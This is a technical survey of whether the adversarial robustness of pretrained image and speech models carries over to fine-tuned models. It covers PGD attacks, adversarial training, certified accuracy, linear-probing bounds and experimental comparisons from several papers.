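# Whether the robustness of pretrained models survives fine-tuning

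## What it means for robustness to survive fine-tuning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. An ordinary neural network has almost no defence against it. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah et al., 2019) reports that one such network, tested on a standard collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10, classified 95.01% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.00% of the attacked ones. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes. Researchers usually measure it separately from resistance to accidental damage such as blur or sensor noise.

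Developers can train a model to be robust, though this has drawbacks. But many developers no longer train models from scratch. They download a network that someone else has pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller dataset for their own task. Whoever pretrained the network may have made it robust, but the developers who fine-tune it may change any of its weights, often without considering attacks.

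*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers attackers who download a public pretrained network, prepare adversarial examples on it, and rely on them to work against models that others have fine-tuned from it. The downstream developer controls only what happens after pretraining.

### Attacks within a budget

Researchers define how slight the change must be by setting a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps in every value. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

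Take a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y).$$

Solving this exactly is out of reach for large networks in general, so attacks approximate it. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both testing and training. PGD starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the model's answer worse, and moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ that way. If the result lies outside the budget, the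 algorithm projects it back to the nearest allowed image, an operation written $\Pi$. Then it repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right)\right).$$

PGD-20 is an attack that takes twenty steps of projected gradient descent. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single full-size step. Both need access to the model's weights.

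### Adversarial training

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack above, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the loss averaged over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images using the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images.

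On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, adversarial training gave Mądry and colleagues a network with 87.3% clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly) and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Ordinary training gave the same architecture 95.2% clean accuracy, about eight points higher. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of robust fine-tuning, puts the computation for adversarial fine-tuning at roughly ten times that of ordinary fine-tuning when each image needs ten attack steps.

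Inheriting robustness is appealing because one laboratory could take on these burdens once and everyone who fine-tunes its model would benefit. Few laboratories have done so. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that almost none of the widely used models in public repositories are robust.

### Backbone, head and ways of adapting them

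A pretrained classifier has two parts. The backbone, also called the encoder, turns an image into features, a list of numbers that summarises the image. The head, usually a single linear layer, turns the features into one score per class. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) writes this as $f(x) = W g_\theta(x)$, where $g_\theta$ is the backbone and the matrix $W$ is the head. A new task normally has new classes, so it needs a new head whether or not the backbone changes.

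In linear probing, the developer trains only the new head and leaves the backbone frozen. In full fine-tuning, every weight in both parts may change. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning lies between the two. LoRA, for example, freezes the pretrained weight matrices and learns small corrections to some of them, each the product of two narrow matrices. Adapters are small extra modules between the existing layers, and bias-only tuning updates just the constant terms and the head. These methods train far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) applied LoRA to ViT-B, an image transformer with about 86 million weights, and trained 4.7 million.

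Which weights move is one decision; which data move them is another. Clean fine-tuning uses unaltered downstream images, and adversarial fine-tuning applies adversarial training to them. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, cover all the combinations with one formula, in which $\theta$ now stands for the frozen weights and $\hat\theta$ for the tunable ones:

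$$\min_{\hat\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y;\, \theta \cup \hat\theta) \right].$$

The attack runs through the whole network, but training updates only $\hat\theta$. A developer can therefore do adversarial linear probing, which trains a head on attacked images and leaves the backbone unchanged. Setting ε to zero gives clean fine-tuning.

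### Accuracy under attack and accuracy with a proof

Researchers want to know a model's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. As *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, checking every allowed change to an image is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images that withstand it. The attack may miss a change that would have worked, so the count is an upper estimate, and a stronger attack can only lower it. For example, at the same budget, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

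*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that counts a model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. On 49 published models with deterministic defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. One defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. AutoAttack has since become a common yardstick, and a robustness figure based only on a short PGD run deserves some suspicion.

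Certified accuracy approaches the true value from below. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change within the stated radius alters the answer. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, describe the difference in terms of the inner maximisation: an attack finds a lower bound on the worst loss, and a certification method computes an upper bound. If even the upper bound leaves the correct class ahead, no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The verifier's errors go in the safe direction, since it may fail to certify an input that is in fact robust. Hence

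$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The developers of one model in Croce and Hein's comparison trained it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, aiming for provable guarantees. Its certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, was 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound, was 93.96%, so the true figure is within a range of 0.64 points.

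Papers do not use terms consistently, which can mislead readers who compare them. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the upper bound that attacks provide, while *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses it for the lower bound from a verifier.

Certified accuracy is also measured on a test set, so it does not guarantee that a deployed system's prediction on the next image will be robust. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that, to provide this guarantee, the system has to run the certification procedure on each input it receives and attach a certificate to each prediction.

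### Three questions that are easy to run together

A claim that robustness "survived" fine-tuning can mean that the adapted model is robust on its new task. Researchers can test this directly, by attack or by proof, without knowing the model's history. Subtracting the model's robustness score on the new task from its score on the original task doesn't show how much robustness was lost, because the two tasks use different images and classes. The useful comparisons are with a non-robust backbone fine-tuned in the same way, or a model adversarially trained from scratch, both tested on the new task.

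The claim can also mean that the robustness came from the backbone, but robustness on the new task does not establish this. Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned an ordinary, non-robust Swin transformer on Caltech, a collection of object photographs, and measured 57.16% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255. The backbone had almost no robustness to pass on, so fine-tuning must have produced nearly all of it. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned one robust backbone twice, once on clean images and once adversarially. They count the clean run's robustness as inherited and the additional robustness of the adversarial run as acquired. For a Swin transformer on Caltech256, they attribute 99% of the final robustness to adversarial training when all the weights were updated, and 13% when only the head was. The split is only an accounting method, since the two runs end with different weights,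 but that would not easily explain such a large difference.

Finally, the claim can mean that a certificate issued for the old weights still applies. A certificate is a theorem about one particular function, so a fine-tuned model can be robust on its new task even though its old certificate is void. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) notes that guarantees may fail even after a developer quantizes or prunes a network, which means storing its weights at lower precision or deleting some of them. Fine-tuning usually changes far more. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) gives a small example in which two verified networks were retrained. A digit classifier kept its verified properties, mainly because the retraining procedure used the old certificates to generate extra training data. A network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft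 collision-avoidance system, lost one of its properties and needed repair. Finding out which outcome had occurred required checking the new weights.

### Comparing results

Robust accuracy means little without clean accuracy beside it. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs. Model A classifies 90 correctly, and 45 under an attack at 4/255. Model B classifies 50 correctly, and 45 under the same attack. Both have a robust accuracy of 45%, but the attack overturns half of A's correct answers and only a tenth of B's, and A is much more accurate when there is no attack. A third model ignores its input and always answers "dog". If ten of the photographs show dogs, its clean, robust and certified accuracy are all 10%, whatever the attack budget. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD behaved similarly, predicting a single class for every input.

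Suppose next that another team attacks model A at 8/255, and only 20 correct answers remain. A and B have the same accuracy under attack at 4/255, and nobody has tested B at 8/255. A reader who finds "A, 20%" in one paper and "B, 45%" in another therefore can't conclude that B is more than twice as robust.

Both effects appear in Ngnawé and colleagues' results on Caltech. Two versions of adversarial fine-tuning, applied to the same vision transformer, gave similar robust accuracies at a budget of 4/255 (41.64% and 41.69%) but different clean accuracies (68.14% and 78.73%). The Swin transformer's robust accuracy was 57.16% at 4/255 but 38.10% when the team used the same procedure to train and test at 8/255. They propose measuring expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. On this measure, the two fine-tuned vision transformers differ clearly, at 55.07%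 and 60.71%.

Budgets in different norms are even harder to compare. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses 75 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞, all standard choices, and no conversion makes the resulting accuracies interchangeable. Notation also varies, with some papers writing "ε = 8" for what others call 8/255. A fair comparison therefore needs the same test set, norm, budget and attack, with clean accuracy reported throughout.

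### How the question arose

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, showed that robust pretraining could improve robustness on a later task. They adversarially pretrained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five epochs, or passes through the data. Compared with adversarial training from scratch, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so the gain was in robustness rather than overall accuracy. Later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered the pretrained models' robust accuracy to 54.92% on CIFAR-10 and 28.42% on CIFAR-100.

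Hendrycks and colleagues' design left the source of the robustness open because they fine-tuned on attacked images, even when they trained only the last layer. Later the same year, Shafahi and colleagues trained the new model on clean images only, so any robustness it showed had to come from the source network. They found that the new model kept some of the robustness when the backbone was frozen, but could lose it when the whole network was retrained.

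## What a frozen robust backbone passes on to a new classifier

When a developer trains only a new linear head, the backbone still computes the same features for each image, so an attacker can move those features exactly as far as before. Whether that movement changes the prediction depends on the head. For this case, Nern and colleagues proved one theorem that bounds how much an attack can increase the loss and another that gives a condition under which an attack cannot change the prediction.

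### A bound on the increase in loss

The head multiplies the features $g_\theta(x)$ by the matrix $W$ to give one score, or logit, per class. If an input change $\delta$ shifts the features by $\Delta g = g_\theta(x+\delta) - g_\theta(x)$, the logit of class $i$ changes by $W_i \cdot \Delta g$, where $W_i$ is the row of $W$ for that class. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most $\|W_i\|_2 \, \|\Delta g\|_2$, so no logit can change by more than the length of the longest row times the length of the shift.

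A limit on the logits gives a limit on the loss. A loss is $C$-Lipschitz if moving the logits by some amount changes the loss by at most $C$ times that amount. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, Nern and colleagues prove that $C = 2$ when the largest change in any single logit is the measure of movement. Averaging over $n$ images gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x_i+\delta),y_i) - L(f(x_i),y_i)\right] \;\le\; C \cdot \max_k \|W_k\|_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g_\theta(x_i+\delta)-g_\theta(x_i)\|_2 .$$

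The last factor is the adversarial sensitivity score, which is the largest shift in the features that an allowed input change can cause, averaged over the images. It depends on the backbone, the images and the budget, but not on labels or a head, so a developer can estimate it before starting on the new task.

The full theorem covers the whole distribution the images are drawn from. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the expected gap between adversarial and clean loss is at most the right-hand side above plus $C_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$, where $C_2$ is an upper limit on the loss. The extra term accounts for sampling error, and is about 0.14 for 10,000 images at 95% confidence if the loss never exceeds 10. The images must be drawn independently and not used to fit the head.

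In practice the bound is loose. When Nern and colleagues moved a robust CIFAR-100 backbone to CIFAR-10, the longest row of the head had length 4.4 and the sensitivity score was 0.98. This gives a bound of about 8.6, while the measured gap in loss was 0.74. Across the six combinations of backbone and task they tried, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the measured gap.

It is more useful for identifying the two factors that matter, which are the backbone's sensitivity and the size of the head's weights. Adversarial training can greatly reduce the sensitivity. In a small network trained to read the orientation of simple shapes, the sensitivity score at a budget of 16/255 was 23.80 after ordinary training and 2.29 after adversarial training. Penalising large weights reduced the length of the head's longest row of weights for CIFAR-10 from 4.4 to 2.1, and the gap in loss from 0.74 to 0.46.

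However, a smaller gap in loss does not necessarily mean that the model classifies more attacked images correctly. Halving every weight in a linear head halves every logit and usually narrows the gap, but the highest logit remains the highest, so the model's predictions stay the same on both clean and attacked images.

### When a prediction cannot change

The theorem about predictions avoids this problem. Suppose the model assigns image $x$ to class $y$. After an input change, its lead over a rival class $j$ is

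$$f(x+\delta)_y - f(x+\delta)_j = \left[f(x)_y - f(x)_j\right] + (W_y - W_j)\cdot\Delta g .$$

The bracket is the original lead. The final term may be negative, but by Cauchy–Schwarz it is never below $-\|W_y - W_j\|_2\,\|\Delta g\|_2$. Class $y$ therefore stays ahead of $j$ as long as the shift is smaller than the original lead divided by $\|W_y - W_j\|_2$. Requiring this for every rival gives the condition

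$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_\theta(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\ne y}\frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2} .$$

The right-hand side is the normalized margin, which is the distance from the image's features to the nearest decision boundary. Doubling the head's weights doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so this distance stays the same.

If an image has a logit of 5.0 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog", and the two corresponding rows of the head are a distance of 2 apart, the normalized margin is $(5.0-3.2)/2 = 0.9$. If no allowed change to the image can move the features by more than 0.7, the difference between the logits cannot fall below $1.8 - 2\times 0.7 = 0.4$, and the prediction is safe. If some change can move them by 1.1, the guarantee no longer applies. The prediction may still hold, because the features would have to move towards the boundary with "dog"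 to change it.

The class with the second-highest logit can have a more distant decision boundary than a class with a lower logit. If we add a third class, "fox", with a logit of 2.6 and a row at a distance of 4 from the cat's row, its boundary with "cat" is only $(5.0-2.6)/4 = 0.6$ away. A possible shift of 0.7 now breaks the condition, even though "dog" has a higher logit than "fox".

A frozen backbone also limits the margins any head can achieve. *CANDOR* (2026), a study of frozen encoders for medical images, proves this for decisions between two classes. For a linear head, this means two images with opposite labels can both lie at distance $m$ from the boundary, on the correct sides, only if their features are at least $2m$ apart. If a cat and a dog have features 1.2 apart, any linear boundary between them passes within 0.6 of at least one of them. If an attacker can shift both sets of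 features by 0.7, no linear head can keep both images at least that far from the boundary on the correct sides. The head may still classify both correctly when there is no attack.

### Why an attack does not supply the certificate

The condition concerns the largest shift over every allowed input change. Nern and colleagues estimated it with PGD, directing the attack to move the features as far as possible instead of raising the loss. A certificate needs an upper bound on the largest shift, but PGD gives a lower bound because another change may move the features further. In the example with a margin of 0.9, PGD might find a shift of 0.7 while an undiscovered change moves the features by 1.0.

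For the same reason, the share of images that appear to meet the condition is an upper estimate. Nern and colleagues found that every such image also withstood a PGD attack on the classifier. This agrees with the theorem, since any change that alters a prediction must move the features at least as far as the normalized margin. A successful attack on the classifier for one of these images would have exposed a shift that the attack on the features had missed. But the result adds little assurance, because both attacks used the same algorithm, with twenty steps and the same step size, and could easily have missed the same changes.

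### How much robustness a clean-trained head inherits

Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a robust network on clean images from the original dataset. The network's robust accuracy did not fall, which suggested that the robustness lay in the features. They then froze the backbones of several networks and trained new heads for other tasks, again on clean images only. The table gives the results under PGD-20.

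| Backbone trained on | New task | Budget | Robust backbone: clean accuracy | Robust backbone: accuracy under attack | Ordinary backbone: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.05% | 17.70% | 83.05% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 8/255 | 58.48% | 15.86% | 71.44% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The same half | 8/255 | 64.96% | 25.16% | 80.20% |
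| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.59% | 11.63% | 49.66% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.33% | 22.66% | 90.49% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.88% | 15.21% | 72.84% |

With ordinary backbones, accuracy under attack never exceeded 0.05%, so almost all the robustness in the table comes from the robust backbones. Hua and colleagues also found that linear probing is especially good at preserving robustness from pretraining.

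Shafahi and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-100 helps to explain the losses. They divided the dataset's 100 classes at random into two halves, so the images in both had the same size and style. Robust accuracy was still about nine points lower on the classes that the backbone had not seen. Averaged over the two halves, the new classifiers had 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy, close to the 59.87% and 22.76% of a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes. The comparison favours the new classifiers, because each chose among only 50 classes.

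A classifier on the frozen ImageNet backbone was much less robust than a model adversarially trained on the new task. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained from scratch on enlarged CIFAR-10 images at 5/255 reached 53.11% robust accuracy, against 22.66% with the frozen backbone. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 29.54% and 15.21%. But with very few training images per class, the frozen robust backbone had higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch or fine-tuning on attacked images. With more images, fine-tuning on attacked images gave the most robust model.

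In every row of the table, the robust backbone also had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary one, but this does not always happen. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared frozen ImageNet backbones on 12 new tasks and measured only clean accuracy. The best robust backbone reached 95.50% on CIFAR-10, against 81.29% for the best ordinary one, and was at least slightly ahead on the other 11 tasks. They searched over several architectures and training budgets for each task, which probably explains part of the difference from the earlier result. For most tasks, the best training budget was about a tenth of the best one for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

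Researchers have also asked whether diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise, can serve as robust backbones without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes earlier work by Yagoda and colleagues (2025), who trained heads on frozen diffusion features and found robustness only slightly below that of adversarially trained models. In its own test on CIFAR-10, however, a linear head on the frozen features was not competitive without robust training. The added noise was fixed in that test, so randomness could not hinder the attack, which may explain part of the disagreement.

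### Deeper heads and a false gain

A linear head on the robust ImageNet features could fit only 88.84% of the CIFAR-100 training images. Shafahi and colleagues therefore tried heads with up to five hidden layers of 2,048 units each. One hidden layer was enough to fit all the training images, but accuracy on new images did not improve.

Accuracy under PGD, however, seemed to rise as the head grew deeper. It did the same with the ordinary backbone, going from 0.00% with no hidden layers to 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five. The team suspected that masked gradients were the cause. When a model fits its data perfectly, the cross-entropy loss can become so flat that its gradient almost vanishes. PGD then has no useful direction to follow, even if adversarial examples are close by.

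To check, they used an attack by Carlini and Wagner (CW), whose loss works directly on the logits and does not flatten in this way. The ordinary backbone's accuracy fell to 0.00%, so its apparent robustness was an artefact of the earlier attack. Models with the robust backbone stayed robust under CW, even with several hidden layers in the head. This is encouraging for developers who want more than a linear head, though the theorems of Nern and colleagues do not cover such heads.

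### One backbone, very different results

Nern and colleagues tested linear probing with two robust backbones from a public collection. One has about 46 million weights and was trained on CIFAR-100, and the other has about 66 million and was trained on ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing, 28 by 28 pixels) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, 150 by 150 pixels). The last column gives the share of images that met the margin condition, as estimated with PGD.

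| Backbone and budget | New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
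| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

On most tasks, only a minority of the images that withstood the attack met the condition. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the CIFAR-100 backbone gave 42.2% robust accuracy, but only 13.4% of images met the condition. An appendix to the paper gives somewhat different shares for the three CIFAR-100 rows (11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1%), so the exact values deserve little weight.

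The 42.2% also looks surprisingly high compared with the 17.70% that Shafahi and colleagues measured for a transfer between the same two datasets at the same budget. A better backbone explains some of the difference. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, lists the newer CIFAR-100 network at 31.85% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the older source network scored 22.76% under PGD-20, a weaker attack.

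The attack probably explains some of it too. When Nern and colleagues trained a new head for CIFAR-100 itself, their PGD attack left 46.8% robust accuracy, about 15 points above the AutoAttack figure for the original network. The heads differ, but their clean accuracies are close (67.3% and 68.75%), so a weaker attack is the most likely reason for most of the gap. The team chose the step size that gave the highest sensitivity scores, which may not be the best one for attacking a classifier. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench* that a poor step size can make a model look more robust than it is.

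Robust accuracy also depends on the size of the changes allowed. The 85.3% on Intel Image is for changes of at most 1/255, compared with the 4/255 that Croce and colleagues use for ImageNet models and 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone.

### Distribution shift and the sensitivity score

The three ImageNet rows use the same backbone, budget and type of head, but their robust accuracy ranges from 85.3% to zero. Clean accuracy did not predict these differences. It was slightly higher on CIFAR-10, where the attack made most of the correct predictions wrong, than on Intel Image, where it changed few of them.

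The sensitivity score can serve as a warning. At 1/255, the ImageNet backbone scored 1.27 on ImageNet images, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. The attack could therefore move the features of a clothing picture about forty times as far as those of a typical ImageNet photograph. Adversarial training had kept the features stable for images like those in the training set, but it did not directly constrain them for very different images.

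Nern and colleagues therefore recommend computing the score on unlabelled images from both the pretraining data and the new task. Robustness is likely to carry over to a linear head if both scores are similarly small, but probably won't if the score on the new task is much higher. This advice applies only while the backbone stays frozen, because they found no such relationship when fine-tuning changed all the weights.

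They tested the link with distribution shift by adding increasing amounts of noise or blur to CIFAR-100 and training a new head each time. With the heaviest noise, clean accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.6%, robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 40.9%, and the score rose from 0.835 to 0.949. The heaviest zoom blur lowered clean accuracy by nearly the same amount, to 63.9%, but robust accuracy fell further, to 35.5%, and the score rose to 1.195. The score thus tracked a difference in robustness that barely showed in clean accuracy.

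The CIFAR-10 failure came partly from the team enlarging the images from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256, which turned each original pixel into a block of 64. Enlarging to only 128 by 128 raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. At 64 by 64, robust accuracy was 48% and clean accuracy was 64%. A smaller image also has fewer pixel values for the attacker to change, which may account for some of the improvement. Salman and colleagues also found that resolution affects transfer. They suggest that enlarging small images makes the classes easier to separate, because a difference in one pixel is repeated across many.

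The same experiment shows that the score is coarse. Changing the image size from 256 to 128 pixels more than tripled robust accuracy but lowered the score only from 15.7 to 12.7, still about ten times its value on ImageNet. Robustness does not always transfer poorly from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues also enlarged the images, to 224 by 224, but measured 22.66% robust accuracy at 5/255, higher than in this experiment even though the changes were five times as large. The two experiments used different backbones and attack settings, so the comparison does not show why their results differ.

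Sensitivity scores from different backbones are not comparable. Multiplying all of a backbone's features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten would leave the classifier's behavior unchanged but make the backbone's score ten times higher. Even for one backbone, the score doesn't account for the margins. The CIFAR-100 backbone was about twice as sensitive on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet its robust accuracy was 14 points higher on Fashion-MNIST.

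### Changing the shift and the margin separately

In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) worked on each side of the margin condition in turn. They used three speech models and four tasks, including recognising keywords and identifying speakers. The attacker could add noise at 30 decibels below the recording, which limits the noise's ℓ2 norm to about 3% of the recording's. They counted an answer as robust only if it survived all four attacks.

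Robust accuracy was between 0.5% and 7.5% on all 12 combinations of model and task when the original backbones were frozen. The team then trained each backbone on unlabelled speech to keep its features stable under attack, froze it, and trained a classifier on clean data. Robust accuracy rose by 46.4 points on average, and clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

In speech models of this kind, the classifier usually takes as input a weighted mix of the backbone's layers, with weights that depend on the task. Stabilising only the last layer gave an average robust accuracy 21.7 points lower than stabilising all of them. The classifier was also using features from the earlier layers, and at most of those layers the features still changed a lot.

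Smaller feature shifts did not always improve robust accuracy. The training also included a penalty for departing from the original features of clean speech. Without that penalty, one of the models had the most stable features, which the attack moved 93.2% less than in the original backbone, compared with 81.8% less with it. But its robust accuracy was 30.3 points lower than with the penalty, and its clean accuracy was 18.7 points lower. Training can make features stable by making them all alike, which also brings them closer to the decision boundaries.

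Mousavi and colleagues froze the backbone and adjusted the head to increase the normalized margin, using only clean data. This raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points on average and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Training the head on attacked recordings instead raised robust accuracy by another 2.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by a further 2.1. They compared the frozen approach with adversarial training of the whole network for each task on only one model, where average robust accuracy was 50.4% with the frozen backbone and 63.0% with full training. Preparing the backbone took a one-time 18.9 hours on a single graphics processor, and adjusting the head then took 0.37 hours per task, compared with 10.7 for full adversarial training.

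## How robustness is lost when the backbone's weights change

A frozen backbone limits how far an attack can move an image's features. Full fine-tuning removes that limit because it also changes the function that computes the features. In several experiments, clean fine-tuning erased nearly all of a robust backbone's robustness. In others, full fine-tuning left the model more robust than linear probing did, so an explanation of the loss has to account for both results.

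### Why clean training favours fragile features

Clean fine-tuning of the whole network solves

$$\min_{W,\,\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ L(W g_\theta(x), y) \right].$$

Unlike the adversarial training objective, this one contains no input change $\delta$, so its value depends only on the model's outputs for unaltered images. If two backbones give identical features on those images, they have the same loss, even if an attack can move one backbone's features ten times as far as the other's.

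Without a penalty to limit it, the feature shift tends to grow, because fragile features help to classify clean images. Suppose each input has one robust feature and 100 fragile ones, and the label is +1 or −1. The robust feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each fragile feature equals 0.25 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the sign of a single fragile feature matches the label only about 60% of the time. Averaging all 100 cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.4% of the time.

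If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5, a classifier that uses only the robust feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.5 cannot reverse the sign of a feature whose value is 1 or -1. The same attack moves the average of the fragile features from 0.25 on the correct side to 0.25 on the wrong side. The linear classifier with the lowest cross-entropy loss on clean data combines both kinds of feature, and its accuracy is 99.8% on clean data but about 1.3% under this attack.

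A robust backbone is like the classifier that uses only the robust feature. When clean fine-tuning begins, the model still misclassifies some images or classifies them with low confidence, and giving weight to any fragile feature that predicts the label reduces the loss on those images. Gradient descent therefore starts adding such features at the first step. In a deep network, it can also change the filters that compute the features so that they respond more strongly to a faint texture. This helps with clean images, but it also lets an attacker who alters the texture change the features more.

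Clean training also tends to widen the gaps between logits, and a wider normalized margin protects a prediction. Robustness falls when the logit shift that a perturbation can cause grows faster than the margin. Training still pushes these gaps wider after the model classifies every training image correctly, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows.

Gradient descent may have a further bias towards fragile solutions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied data in which each class consists of several clusters with distinct features. They proved that gradient descent tends to set each hidden unit's weights to an average of the cluster centres, even though the network could have used the features separately. A small change directed against that average then makes the network misclassify the input. Their theorem covers a network's initial training,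 not the fine-tuning of a robust one, but it suggests that clean training won't necessarily find a robust solution even when one exists.

### Retraining a robust network block by block

Shafahi and colleagues tested how much of a robust network can be retrained on clean images before it loses its robustness. They used two Wide-ResNets (convolutional networks built from a series of blocks), one adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. They divided each network into 17 blocks, replaced the weights of the last block with random values, and trained that block on clean images for 20,000 iterations while the rest stayed frozen. They then repeated the experiment with the last two blocks, the last three, and so on through the whole network. The images came from each network's original dataset, so a change of task could not explain any loss of robustness.

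Retraining only the final normalisation block and the linear layer slightly raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Robust accuracy dropped suddenly as more blocks were retrained. The early and middle blocks evidently held something that the network could not relearn from clean images.

A sudden drop is what one would expect if each retrained block amplifies an attack a little more than before. If block $l$ can stretch a change in its input by a factor of at most $K_l$, then

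$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \;\le\; K_1 K_2 \cdots K_{17}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Raising each factor by 20% would multiply this limit by about 22, since $1.2^{17} \approx 22$. The actual shift may be far below the limit, so the calculation only illustrates how small changes can compound.

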